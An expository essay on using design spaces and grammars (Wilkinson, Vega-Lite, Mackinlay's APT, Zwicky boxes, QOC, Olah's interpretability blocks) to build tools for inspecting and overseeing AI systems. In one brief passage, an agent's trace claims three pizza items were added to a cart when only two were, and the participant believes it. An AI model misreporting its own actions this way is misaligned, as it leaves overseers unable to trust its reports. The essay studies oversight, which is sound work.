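# Compositional design spaces for tools that let people inspect AI systems

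## What is a design space, and what can be inspected in an AI system?

Tools for inspecting AI systems let people examine a system's outputs, its internals, or the steps it took, to learn what it does and why. People have mostly built these tools one at a time, as needed. Human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, suggests another approach, which is to list the choices that distinguish one possible tool from another, combine the options into a design space, and examine every combination. The grammar of graphics did this for charts. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) tried it on neural networks in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, objecting that researchers usually study inspection techniques in isolation. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) has since laid out another design space, for ways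 of interacting with a model's internals.

Suppose a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, plans to visit the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year and wants to know whether annual passes would save money. They ask an AI agent, an AI system that can act as well as answer, and it browses the web and returns a figure. Someone then has to decide whether the figure is right. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) gave people this task in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. The agent often failed to find the youth price and used an estimate instead. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which matters if residents pay a different price. Someone who sees only the final dollar figure can't tell that it rests on an estimate or an assumption about residency.

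The software could help by drawing a flowchart of the agent's steps. It could also show a checklist of the answer's requirements (the right ages, four visits) along with the agent's assumptions, or attach a source to each claim. Or it could provide the raw log, with every click and scroll, and leave the family to interpret it.

Each of these is a sensible thing to build, and a programmer with a deadline would probably build whichever came to mind first. The result would be an ad hoc tool, built to meet an immediate need without a systematic comparison of alternatives. *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design* (2024) relays an observation by the design researcher Nigel Cross that engineers tend to pursue their first idea and often neglect others that might do better. Shaw and Petre (2024), in *Design Spaces and How Software Designers Use Them*, add that designers often stop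 searching once they have an acceptable option. Working this way is nothing to be ashamed of, but it leaves the value of the neglected options unknown.

### Dimensions and cells

A design space is the set of possible designs for a problem, described by the choices that distinguish them. Shaw and Petre repeat a definition that Mary Shaw, a software engineering researcher, gave about a decade earlier: "a discrete Cartesian space in which the dimensions correspond to design decisions". Discrete means each choice has separate options, and Cartesian means the options for different choices combine like rows and columns in a grid. Each choice is a dimension, and each option is a value. One value from every dimension makes a cell, which represents a complete design.

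The aquarium displays differ in what they show and in how they show it. Crossing those two dimensions gives six cells:

| | The agent's steps | The sources of the answer | The requirements of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Diagram** | flowchart | (empty) | (empty) |
| **Text** | raw log | answer with citations | checklist |

Four cells hold the displays above. The other two hold designs not yet mentioned: a map of which web pages support which part of the answer, and a diagram that links each requirement to the step that met it. These designs may or may not be useful. A third dimension, whether the display appears during the agent's run or afterwards, doubles the number of cells to twelve. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) cites a finding that developers do little live monitoring of coding agents and more often review the work afterwards, so the timing of a display matters in practice.

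The grid also needs a dimension for level of detail. Without one, a three-line summary of the agent's steps would fall in the same cell as the raw log, though reading three lines is very different from reading three hundred. A design space contains only the differences its author thought to include, and Shaw and Petre acknowledge that design spaces are helpful but incomplete.

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *IDEA*, put the idea formally. A design space is a set of dimensions D₁, D₂, …, Dₙ, where dimension Dᵢ has mᵢ values, and a design selects from each dimension. If it takes exactly one value from each, the number of cells is

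m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ.

Their worked example is a space for articles about data. It has five kinds of headline, four aims, four structures, four narrative perspectives and eighteen storytelling devices, which makes 5 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 18 = 5,760 cells. They also let a writer use several devices at once, which raises the count to nearly 84 million. That is too many to review by hand, so a space of that size needs rules that exclude bad combinations, a search method, or both.

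Designers can also start from the parts. A primitive is a basic part of an interface, such as a screenshot, a highlight, a checkbox, or a link from a sentence to its source. Composition means putting primitives together, and a grammar is a set of primitives with rules for which combinations are valid (a highlight needs something to highlight). Olah and colleagues treat an interface as a union of elements that each show one type of content in one style. People seem to combine parts readily once they have seen some. When Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to describe their ideal display, several wanted mixtures, such as a flowchart with citations.

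### What there is to inspect

Outputs are the easiest thing to access, because an inspector only has to use the system. But a single output reveals little, since some faults appear only across many. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, report on a 2025 seminar where a working group discussed software that matches applicants to jobs. The group distinguished failures in a single match from failures such as long-term discrimination, which take many matches to see. If a company screens résumés with a language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, an inspector could submit 500 résumés twice, changing only the name at the top, and compare the scores. The scores for any one pair might differ by chance, but chance is an unlikely explanation for a gap that persists over 500 pairs. A tool for this work would mostly sort, group and compare outputs.

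The same inspector might want to look inside the system. Nearly all current AI runs on neural networks, which are programs made of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes in numbers from the layer before it, weighs them, and passes on a single number, its activation. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Olah and colleagues worked with GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and pictured each hidden layer as a cube of activations. Two dimensions of the cube correspond to positions in the photograph, and the third to the different detectors the network runs at every position. When the photograph shows a Labrador retriever, a detector for floppy ears has a high activation where the ears are.

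A high activation means that the network detected something. It doesn't mean that the detection mattered. For that, researchers use attribution, an estimate of how much one part of the input or the network contributed to a result. Olah and colleagues use a simple version, which multiplies the neuron's activation by the rate at which the output rises as that activation rises:

attribution = a × ∂y/∂a

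Here a is the activation and y is the score for some class. If the floppy-ear neuron had an activation of 3, and each extra unit added 0.5 to the Labrador score, its attribution would be 1.5. A grass detector with an activation of 10 would get an attribution of zero if extra activation didn't change the score. The formula is a linear approximation of a nonlinear relationship, and the same researchers suspect that none of the existing attribution methods is quite right. This is a problem of faithfulness, the degree to which a display reflects what the model computes.

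*ICA Lens* (2026) describes a viewer for the internals of a few small language models, including GPT-2 Small. For each token (a word or a piece of one), the viewer lists the activation patterns that respond most strongly, each with example texts and a working label. Its makers built it because they needed to label the patterns their own method had found, so it looks like an ad hoc tool in the sense above.

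The test with 500 pairs of résumés would show that names change the scores, and looking inside the screener might show why. In a hopeful proposal, Huang and colleagues imagine a hiring manager who uses the screener's internals to find out whether it relies on names or on hints about where applicants live, and who then edits the internals to remove that reliance.

Agents differ from earlier generative models because they take actions that directly change their surroundings and any system they are linked to (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*). They also leave a trace, which a single answer lacks. The trace is the record of an agent's plans, actions and observations that a person gets to see. For a browsing agent, it may include planned steps, a description of each action and its reason, summaries, citations and screenshots.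 For a coding agent, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) lists calls to other programs, the results of those calls, and a running commentary.

A full trace is the most detailed record available, but it is tedious to read. *HANSEL* (2026) describes a shopping agent that keeps retrying its searches and switching between pages. The trace logs every click and every note of failure, though none of them contributes to the final answer. Traces can also be wrong. In one session that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran, an agent was ordering a pizza, and its log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed the log, but the agent had added only two.

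### Who is looking, and what counts as better

Oversight is inspection with the power to correct, stop or reject what the system does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as monitoring together with intervention, and they judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which means many organisations will need interfaces for it.

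The people who use these tools want different things. A researcher wants to know how a network works and may spend a week on one layer, so saving an hour matters little. For a researcher, catching an error mostly means rejecting a false explanation of the model. A professional auditor checks someone else's system, has many cases to review, and must defend the findings afterwards, so false accusations matter as well as missed faults. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that oversight typically falls to subject-matter experts or to specialists trained to spot AI failures.

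An everyday user, like the family with the aquarium passes, has a few minutes to check one answer. If checking takes longer than working out the price by hand, the agent was no use. Huang and colleagues find that most existing interfaces to model internals serve expert auditors and few serve lay users. That may be a mistake, because everyday users also investigate and document algorithmic harms on their own, including harms that formal audits miss, as Motahhare Eslami describes in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues.

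For all of these people "better" comes down to some mix of errors caught, time spent and justified confidence. Errors caught sounds like the easy one to measure, but a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, deals with this by counting two things. The hit rate H is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of right answers that the reviewer also rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the standard formulas to people who check AI-assisted work:

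d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the reviewer tells wrong answers from right ones. The criterion c measures how much evidence of a problem the reviewer demands before rejecting, and a negative c means a suspicious reviewer. Imagine a test of 1,000 answers, deliberately overloaded so that 800 are wrong, and three displays to compare:

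| Display | Wrong answers rejected (of 800) | Right answers rejected (of 200) | Correct verdicts (of 1,000) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 552 | 62 | 690 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Clearer | 672 | 32 | 840 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Alarming | 672 | 100 | 772 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Users of the alarming display catch as many errors as users of the clearer one, and their accuracy is eight points higher than with the old display. But they are no better than before at telling wrong answers from right ones. They have become more suspicious, which raised their accuracy because most of the answers were wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) makes this argument about overseers that are language models, and the same arithmetic applies to people.

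Some suspicion is reasonable, though. The right amount depends on how common errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. If one answer in twenty is wrong and the stakes are low, a reviewer should want strong evidence before rejecting an answer, but a radiologist who may be looking at a brain bleed should want much less.

Time is simpler to measure, as the number of minutes a user takes to reach a verdict. Confidence is justified when it matches how often the user is right, so a user who feels 90% sure should be right about nine times in ten. A display can do well on one measure and badly on another. In the last of the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but it didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy.

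### Why a list of tools is not a test of them

Crossing dimensions produces a grid of possible tools, but the grid doesn't show whether any of them works. It therefore can't show on its own that this method finds better oversight interfaces than building tools as the need arises. Olah and colleagues called their own interfaces speculative. An empty cell may be an opportunity, or it may be empty because the idea is bad. Shaw and Petre cite two design theorists, Woodbury and Burrow, who hold that worthy designs make up a vanishingly small part of the space of possibilities, so what matters is whether a designer can get to one. Chen and colleagues complain that the dimensions mostly come from somebody's subjective expertise, which would mean that the systematic method starts from a rather ad hoc choice.

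Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. A display that users like but that doesn't improve their judgement would fit this description.

The obvious remedy is to compare designs by testing them with people, which Langer and colleagues list among the ways to evaluate oversight, but this is slow. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had twelve participants in each of their studies, and the early sessions took an hour each. At that rate, with new participants for every cell, testing the twelve-cell aquarium grid would take 144 participant hours, and testing a space with 5,760 cells would take 69,120. The actual total would be higher, because twelve people is a small group for detecting a modest difference.

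## How do grammars and design-space analyses produce new designs?

When Leland Wilkinson wrote the graphics for SYSTAT, a statistics package, in the 1980s, he wanted to draw every statistical chart he had ever seen. He collected as many kinds as he could find and gave each basic type its own procedure. Wilkinson (2005) recalls in *The Grammar of Graphics* that the code came to about one and a half megabytes. A program built this way can draw only the types its author has collected. Wilkinson redesigned his program in the early 1990s, and in 1999 he published the first edition of the book, which treats a chart as a combination of parts.

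Other researchers took different approaches to the same problem. A charting program from 1986 generates charts, then tests them. Morphological analysis lists the options for each choice and forms every combination. A notation called Questions, Options and Criteria records the alternatives a design team considered and the reasons for its choices. Only some of these methods produce designs, and fewer include a way to tell a good design from a bad one.

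### A chart as a set of parts

Suppose a company has tested several language models and wants a chart of how often each one fails. The data is a table with one row per test. A transformation turns those rows into one error rate per model. A scale converts error rates into distances. If an axis 400 pixels long covers 0 to 20%, an error rate of 12% becomes 12/20 × 400 = 240 pixels. A mark is the shape drawn on the page, here a bar 240 pixels high. Coordinates determine how positions map onto the page, usually with two straight axes at right angles.

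Each part can change while the others stay the same. For example, replacing the bars in a bar chart with points makes a dot plot. Wilkinson's full grammar has seven components, which he meant to be orthogonal, so that any choice for one works with any choice for the others. The components are dimensions of a design space in which very few combinations are impossible.

The best-known demonstration turns a bar chart into a pie chart by changing its coordinate system. Suppose a model made 200 errors, of which 100 were factual, 60 were in reasoning and 40 were in formatting. Stacked in a single bar, these make segments of 50%, 30% and 20%. Polar coordinates locate a point by its angle and its distance from a centre. If height in the bar becomes angle, the segments span 180°, 108° and 72° of a pie. The data, the transformation and the mark stay the same.

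RDocumentation, which hosts manuals for the programming language R, gives code for several such changes in ggplot2, Hadley Wickham's chart library based on Wilkinson's grammar. Together they fill a small grid:

| | Straight axes | Height becomes distance from the centre | Height becomes angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate bars** | bar chart | coxcomb | (no name) |
| **One stacked bar** | stacked bar | bullseye | pie chart |

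Five of the six charts have names. The sixth bends each bar into an arc around a common centre, and the comment beside its code reads "A new type of plot?" Changing one part of an ordinary bar chart produced it, without anyone having to think of it first. This is what Wickham (2010) means in *A layered grammar of graphics* when he writes that a grammar lets people move beyond named graphics.

The same manual page warns that these charts should be used with extreme caution, because polar coordinates have major perceptual problems. The grammar, however, treats pie charts and bar charts as equally valid. A chart, like a sentence, can be grammatical and still make no sense. Nightingale's interview with Wilkinson, *Colorless Green Graphs Sleep Furiously*, takes its title from Noam Chomsky's example of such a sentence.

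A grammar also limits which designs people can express. A ternary plot places points inside a triangle, which requires its own coordinate system. data.europa.eu's *limits of the grammar of graphics and its implementations* reviews three software versions of the grammar and finds no straightforward way to make a ternary plot in any of them. Someone who searched only the designs those tools can readily express would miss it.

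### Adding clicks and drags

People who inspect AI systems filter, zoom and click, and Wilkinson's grammar has no notion of interaction. Satyanarayan, Moritz and colleagues (2017), in *Vega-Lite*, added one. They define a single chart as

unit = (data, transforms, mark type, encodings)

where an encoding assigns a field (a column of the table) to a channel, a visual property such as position, colour or size. The software fills in whatever the user leaves out, such as the axes and the palette. Four operators build larger displays from single charts: layer puts one on top of another, concatenate sets them side by side, facet draws one chart for each subset of the data, and repeat draws one for each of several fields. There are rules about validity. The layer operator accepts only single charts, for example, because laying one composite display over another could mix incompatible structures.

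Interaction comes from a further primitive, the selection, which holds the points the user has picked. A selection can change colours, filter the data, or set the range of another chart's axis. A designer can vary the selection's own properties one at a time. In the team's scatterplot of cars, clicking a dot highlights one car. If the selection's type changes from a point to a list, the user can highlight several. If the selection matches on country of origin, one click highlights every car from that country. Replacing the click with a hover lets the user highlight cars by moving the cursor over them, like a paintbrush. A display of an agent's trace could use the same kind of matching, so that clicking one failed search highlights all the failed searches.

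A designer of a scatterplot grid must also decide whether dragging a box in two of the plots highlights the points in either box, the points in both, or only those in the latest one. Vega-Lite has six settings for this, and the designer can try them all by changing one word.

Systematic variation also produces odd designs. Satyanarayan and colleagues point out that their grammar allows a chart in which the user can pan one axis but only zoom the other, which they concede may not be desirable. Valid parts can also conflict. When the team added panning to a chart that already had box selection, dragging did both at once, so they had to assign one of the two to the shift key.

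*Animated Vega-Lite*, a later extension, adds time both as a channel, like horizontal position, and as a source of events, like a mouse click. This is an efficient way to enlarge a design space, because a new value in an existing dimension combines immediately with everything already there.

Voyager, a chart browser that uses an early version of Vega-Lite, recommends static charts and ranks them by how well people can read them. Satyanarayan and colleagues left ranking interactions to future work.

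### Rejecting and ranking

The idea of ranking generated charts is older than Wilkinson's book. *Automating the Design of Graphical Presentations of Relational Information* (Mackinlay, 1986) describes APT (A Presentation Tool), a program that receives data from another program and designs a chart for it without human help.

Mackinlay considered a simpler approach, an ad hoc list of chart types from which the program would pick. He rejected it after estimating how many different inputs such a program might face. If the input has r relations (tables of linked facts, such as cars and their prices) with d columns each, he counts

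(2ᵈ − 1)ʳ × (dr)! × 3ᵈʳ

different design problems. The first factor covers which columns determine which others, and the second covers which columns the relations share. The third reflects the three types a column can have: names, ordered categories or quantities. Two relations of two columns give 3² × 4! × 3⁴ = 17,496 problems, and four give more than 21 billion. Nobody could be sure that a fixed list held a suitable chart for each of them.

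APT therefore composes charts from primitives, such as a horizontal axis, a set of colours, or a network of nodes and links. Mackinlay got the idea from a diagram much like one he reproduces, which shows university courses. Links run from each course to its prerequisites, and height on the page shows when each course takes place. The diagram combines a network with a vertical axis, and readers need both to see that the department had scheduled advanced databases before the course it depends on.

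APT composes charts by merging parts that encode the same information. If two charts share both axes, it overlays them. If they share one axis, it aligns them along that axis. If their marks represent the same things, it merges the marks, so a dot whose colour encodes one variable and a dot whose size encodes another become a single dot with both that colour and that size.

Generated charts then face two tests. The first is expressiveness. Mackinlay treats a type of chart as a language L and a particular chart as a sentence s in it. A set of facts F is expressible in L if

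there is a sentence s in L such that {facts encoded by s} = F.

The chart must show every fact in the set and no others. A single dot on an axis can't show every fact when a model has two different error rates from two tests, because one dot can't be in two places. It is easier to overlook that a chart shows extra facts. Mackinlay draws a bar chart of cars and the countries they come from, using bar length to represent the country. The chart shows all the data, but the lengths also suggest that American cars are longer or better than the others, which isn't in the data. He replaces the bars with plain marks in a grid, where readers by convention ignore the order of the labels.

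The second test is effectiveness, which compares the charts that express the facts by how accurately people can read them. Mackinlay started from a ranking by the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill, who ordered the ways of showing a quantity by how accurately people judge them. Their ranking had some experimental support. Position comes first, area fifth and colour last. The order is different for names, because colour separates a few categories very well. Mackinlay used existing research on perception to extend the ranking to names and ordered categories, but he had no experiment to confirm the extension, and he calls his theory conjectural. He also left out speed, cost and visual impact.

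The ranking can leave ties, so Mackinlay added a rule that more important information should get a more effective encoding. The user supplies the order of importance.

To show the price and mileage of cars without their names, APT splits the request into one part for each field. It picks the best-ranked primitive for each part, which in both cases is a vertical axis. The two axes can't be combined because a dot can't have two heights, so APT backtracks, gives mileage the next-best primitive, a horizontal axis, and produces a scatter plot. When Mackinlay added weight and repair record to the request, APT used size and colour for them. On a black-and-white screen, colour was unavailable, five shades of grey looked too similar to show the repair record, and size couldn't encode two fields at once, so APT fell back on four bar charts side by side. It used about 200 rules and usually took a minute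 or two per design.

### Thirty-six charts from two columns

A grammar with four channels (horizontal position, vertical position, colour and size) and three marks (point, bar and line) can generate 36 charts from a table with two fields, a model's name and its error rate. The name can go to any of the four channels and the error rate to any of the remaining three, which makes 4 × 3 = 12 assignments. Each assignment can be drawn with any one of the three marks, which makes 12 × 3 = 36 charts.

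Now apply one of Mackinlay's expressiveness rules, which forbids size for names, because people will read bigger as more. Three of the twelve assignments put the name on size, so nine charts go and 27 remain. Ranking the error rate first, as the more important field, gives this order:

| Rank | Error rate shown by | Name shown by | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | position | position on the other axis | 6 |
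| 2 | position | colour | 6 |
| 3 | size | position | 6 |
| 4 | size | colour | 3 |
| 5 | colour | position | 6 |

The six top-ranked charts are bar charts, dot plots and line charts, each drawn vertically or horizontally. Mackinlay allows line charts only for continuous functions, and models are discrete, so the two line charts are also ruled out. That leaves two bar charts and two dot plots, which tie in the ranking, though long model names are easier to read down the side than along the bottom.

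Most people would have drawn the bar chart without this method, but it becomes more useful as the table grows. Adding a third field, the cost of running each model, doubles the number of designs to 4 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72. Only two fields can go on the axes. If error rate and cost matter most, they go there, colour shows the names, and the best design is a scatter plot. Someone who started from the bar chart and looked for a place to add the costs might not have found this design.

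### Crossing everything and striking out

Morphological analysis produces new designs for problems that have no grammar. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at the California Institute of Technology, began developing it in the 1940s and applied it to jet engines, the classification of astronomical objects and the law of space travel. The method starts from the full grid of cells, which *General Morphological Analysis* (Ritchey, 2002) calls a Zwicky box.

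The 36 charts could have come from such a box. Its dimensions would be the channel for the name (four values), the channel for the error rate (four values) and the mark (three values), which gives 48 cells. Twelve of those are impossible because they put both fields on the same channel, and removing them leaves 36.

Most boxes are too big to go through cell by cell. Ritchey's main case is a study of what Sweden should do with its bomb shelters after the Cold War. A simplified version has six dimensions and 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 2,304 cells. The original had ten dimensions and more than 500,000 cells.

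The remedy is the cross-consistency check. The analyst compares values two at a time and marks the pairs that can't coexist. In the shelter study, giving everyone the same quality of shelter contradicts building only in the largest cities, so every cell with both values drops out. In the notation of the previous section, where dimension Dᵢ has mᵢ values, the number of pairs to judge is

the sum of mᵢ × mⱼ over every pair of dimensions i and j.

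The number of cells is the product of the number of values in each dimension, so it grows much faster than the number of pairs as dimensions are added. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) describes a model of how well Swedish rescue services could handle chemical accidents, which has five dimensions and 768 cells but only 144 pairs. One bad pair between two four-valued dimensions eliminates 48 of those cells. Nine dimensions of four values each give 262,144 cells but just 576 pairs. Checking pairs instead of cells saves little work in a small box, such as the chart, whose 48 cells have 40 pairs.

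Ritchey distinguishes three grounds for striking out a pair of values. The values may contradict each other logically, as with the shelters. They may conflict with what people know about the world, as when a strategy for reducing disasters is supposed to prevent an earthquake. Or somebody may object to the combination on ethical or political grounds. He wants analysts to consider these objections last, so that they find out what is possible before they argue about what is desirable. Otherwise, a team designing oversight tools might strike out a display because managers would dislike it, without noticing that it was feasible.

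Checking values two at a time misses conflicts that arise only when three are combined. For example, a reviewer can read a full trace on a phone, given time. A phone can show live updates, and a large monitor can show a full trace live. But a full trace scrolling past live on a phone is unreadable, even though each pair of values would pass the check.

Passing the check means only that a design is consistent. Ritchey's shelter model can list the policies compatible with equal shelter quality, but it can't rank them. He defends the method for other merits, such as forcing a group to define its terms and leaving a record of its judgements.

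### A design space for mice and knobs

In 1991, Card, Mackinlay and Robertson combined Zwicky's approach with Mackinlay's tests in *A Morphological Analysis of the Design Space of Input Devices*. The market was full of mice, joysticks, tablets, gloves and head-worn devices, and they wanted to know how these were related and what was missing.

Their primitives are the physical movements that a device can sense. A device senses position or force, either as an absolute value or as a change, along or around one of three axes. That makes 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 cells. Devices in the same cell can differ in how many values they distinguish. A radio's volume knob senses an absolute angle and varies continuously from 0 to 270 degrees. The knob that switches between off, AM and FM is in the same cell but has three values.

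Three operators combine the primitives. Merge joins two sensors so that every pair of their values is possible. For example, a sensor for sideways movement and one for forward movement together track movement across a flat surface. Layout places devices side by side on a shared panel. Connect feeds the output of one device into another. A mouse uses all three operators by merging two motion sensors, laying them out with buttons, and connecting the result to a cursor.

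Card and colleagues placed every device except voice input from two earlier surveys in this space. New devices come from marking cells that no existing device occupies, or from linking cells in new ways. Card and colleagues admit that many such devices might be undesirable, so they also needed tests to evaluate the designs.

One test is desk space. On a 19-inch screen of that period, a user reaching for the menus needed 173 square inches for a tablet and 43 for a mouse, while a trackball took four whatever the size of the screen. The other is pointing speed, which they estimated from Fitts's law, a long-established formula for how quickly people can hit a target:

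time = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance to the target and S is its width. The logarithm measures the difficulty in bits, and I is the time per bit, which depends heavily on the muscles involved. They used 96 milliseconds per bit for a mouse, 240 for a headmouse (a device that moves the cursor when the user turns their head) and 25 for the fingers. For a word 2.3 centimetres wide and 9.7 centimetres away, the difficulty is log₂(9.7/2.3 + 0.5) = 2.24 bits. These are their times in milliseconds:

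| Target | Mouse | Headmouse | Fingers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | 113 | 280 | 30 |
| Word | 220 | 540 | 56 |
| Character | 440 | 1,100 | 115 |
| Full stop | 690 | 1,710 | 179 |

The headmouse takes more than twice as long for every task, because neck muscles are hard to control finely. A colleague thought the difference was due to practice, so he set out to edit text with a headmouse for eight hours. The difference remained, and he couldn't move his neck for three days.

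The last column points to a device that nobody had built. If a sensor could make full use of the fingers, even hitting a full stop would be quicker than hitting a word with a mouse. This prediction is less certain than the conclusion about the headmouse, because the figure for fingers comes from people inserting pegs under a microscope and assumes a device that adds no delay. Card and colleagues say they don't know whether anyone could reach that speed, but they could see which kind of device to explore before they built a prototype.

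### Keeping the reasons

Allan MacLean, Richard Young, Victoria Bellotti and Thomas Moran published *Questions, Options and Criteria* in 1991. Questions are issues in the design, options are possible answers, and criteria are grounds for choosing among them. AcaWiki's summary of the paper lists assessments as a fourth element. These are lines between options and criteria, solid if the criterion favours the option and dashed if the criterion counts against it.

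For the aquarium passes, a team might ask how the display should show where the price came from. The options could be the raw log, a flowchart, or an answer with citations. If the criteria are "quick to read" and "shows every step", the log gets a dashed line to "quick to read" and a solid line to "shows every step", and the answer with citations gets the reverse. Choosing citations raises a new question about whether each one should link to a whole web page or quote the passage that supports the claim.

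That second question doesn't apply to a team that chose the raw log, so the result is a branching tree. A Zwicky box, by contrast, applies every dimension to every design. A tree is easier to draw up and closer to how people talk in meetings, but nobody has to combine the options systematically, so the diagram leaves out any combination that no one proposes.

The notation records the reasoning behind a design, which the finished product doesn't preserve, as Naver Labs Europe's project page, *Design Space Analysis*, points out. Someone who later wants to replace the citations can see what else the team considered and why they rejected it. Keeping such records takes a lot of effort, though. The page describes groups that filmed their important design meetings and then couldn't find anything in the recordings, and adds that much of the real work happens outside meetings. It leaves open what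 a team should record, because the value of a rationale depends on who will use it.

### Where the tests come from

Set next to each other, the methods differ most in their last two columns:

| Method | How designs arise | Grounds for rejecting a design | How the rest are ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar of graphics | changing or combining parts | breaks the grammar's rules | no ranking |
| Vega-Lite | the same, with selections | breaks the grammar's rules | no ranking of its own |
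| APT | composing primitives | misstates the data | accuracy of reading |
| Morphological analysis | crossing all values | contains an incompatible pair | no ranking |
| Input-device space | composing movements | can't convey what the user means | desk space, pointing speed |
| Questions, Options and Criteria | people propose them | people's judgement | people's judgement |

Evidence on whether any of this led to better products has to come from other fields of design. The two methods that rank designs by calculation don't need a new experiment for each design, because they predict how a whole design will perform from facts about its parts. Mackinlay used earlier measurements of how well people judge positions and areas, and Card and colleagues used measurements of how fast different muscles can aim.

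This could greatly reduce testing. The 5,760 cells for data articles in the previous section come from 5 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 18 = 35 values. At the same twelve hours per test, testing each value once would take 420 hours, compared with 69,120 hours for testing every cell.

The shortcut works only to the extent that parts keep their qualities when combined, and Mackinlay found a case where they don't. Shape and size are both usable channels, but when a chart uses them together, the smallest marks look alike whatever their shape. Oversight interfaces may have more of this trouble than charts do, because the value of a part could depend on the rest of the display and on the person using it. Judging the height of a dot is much the same task whatever the dot stands for, but a citation beside a claim might help a reviewer who has time to open it and give false confidence to one who doesn't.

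## What are the building blocks of an interface to a neural network?

The 2018 article *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* applied the idea of a grammar of charts to neural networks. It starts from the cube of activations at a hidden layer, as a grammar of charts starts from a table of data. Most inspection research at the time dealt with a network's input and output, probably because those have clear meanings. An image classifier, for example, takes in pixel colours and outputs a probability for each class. The activations in a hidden layer are numbers that mean nothing to a reader, so a designer has to decide which to group together and how to show them.

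### Four ways to cut up a layer

One of the GoogLeNet layers the article uses is mixed4d. For a photograph of the usual size, its cube of activations is 14 positions high, 14 wide and 528 channels deep, where each channel is a single detector. The cube therefore holds 14 × 14 × 528 = 103,488 activations, each from one neuron.

The unit into which an interface divides the network is its atom. Olah and colleagues consider four kinds:

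| Atom | What it contains | Number at mixed4d |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | one detector at one position | 103,488 |
| Spatial position | every detector at one position | 196 |
| Channel | one detector at every position | 528 |
| Group | a weighted mixture of positions and channels | the designer chooses, for example 6 |

A display of positions shows where something happened but combines all the detectors at each position, while a display of channels separates the detectors but loses their locations. Knowing that a floppy-ear detector contributed to the answer "Labrador retriever" is more useful if you also know that it did so at the dog's ear. Individual neurons preserve both facts, but 100,000 of them are too many for a person to read.

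### Pictures in place of index numbers

In the blog post announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah and Satyanarayan write that asking which neurons fired normally gets an answer like "neuron 538 fired a little bit", which isn't much use even to an expert. Their semantic dictionary pairs each neuron's activation with a picture of what the neuron detects and sorts the pairs by strength. In one version, moving the cursor across a photograph of a puppy and a kitten shows the four strongest detectors at that point, each with a bar for its activation.

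The pictures come from feature visualization. A program starts with random noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels to raise the neuron's activation, until the image excites the neuron strongly. A designer could instead use real photographs that excite the neuron, but these can mislead. If they all show dogs on lawns, a viewer can't tell whether the neuron responds to the dogs or the grass.

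Olah and colleagues prefer pictures to words, which would be more compact but, they think, lose too much. GoogLeNet has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to differ in how long and droopy the ears are and in what surrounds them. Labelling them all "floppy ear" would hide those differences. Other detectors may respond to things people recognise but have no good word for, such as the column of shimmering light where the sun hits rippling water.

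Language model researchers have run into the same difficulty. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) describes a model's features in a small formal language because ordinary prose is ambiguous. The formal descriptions were as accurate as prose, and in a user study they helped people form accurate ideas of what the features do. So words may be a better choice than the 2018 article supposed, as long as their use is restricted.

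Feature visualization also works on all 528 detectors at one spatial position together. The program searches for an image that activates them in the same mixture as the photograph did there. Repeating this for all 196 positions gives an activation grid, a mosaic in the layout of the original photograph. Making each tile's area proportional to the strength of its activations shows where the network detected features most strongly. Grids for early layers show edges, and those for later layers show more complex shapes and parts of objects.

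*Activation Grids*, a code notebook released with the article, reports that when the program makes each tile independently, some dog snouts face left and others face right, which is distracting. The notebook fixes this with another building block, grouping. It sorts the positions into six groups and lets similar positions share part of their picture.

An activation grid covers only one photograph, but *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) extended the technique to a million. The paper took the activations at one random position in each photograph, arranged them on a flat map with similar ones close together, divided the map into squares, and drew one picture for the average of the activations in each square. It used such a map to explain why a picture of a baseball can switch a classification from "grey whale" to "great white shark". The atlas keeps the content and presentation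 of the activation grid and changes only the atom, from a position in one photograph to an average over many.

### Attribution by place and by detector

Everything so far displays what the network detected. To display what mattered, Olah and colleagues use attribution, the neuron's activation times the rate at which the output rises with it. For an atom made of many neurons, they add up the individual attributions. The attribution of a spatial position is

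a₁ × ∂y/∂a₁ + a₂ × ∂y/∂a₂ + … + a₅₂₈ × ∂y/∂a₅₂₈

with one term for each channel. The attribution of a channel is a similar sum with one term for each of the 196 positions.

Attribution was usually shown as a saliency map, a heatmap of the pixels that most affected the classification. The article argues that a single pixel is a poor unit because its meaning depends on its neighbours and changes with the photograph's brightness. It also criticizes traditional maps for covering only one class at a time and not letting the user examine individual points more closely.

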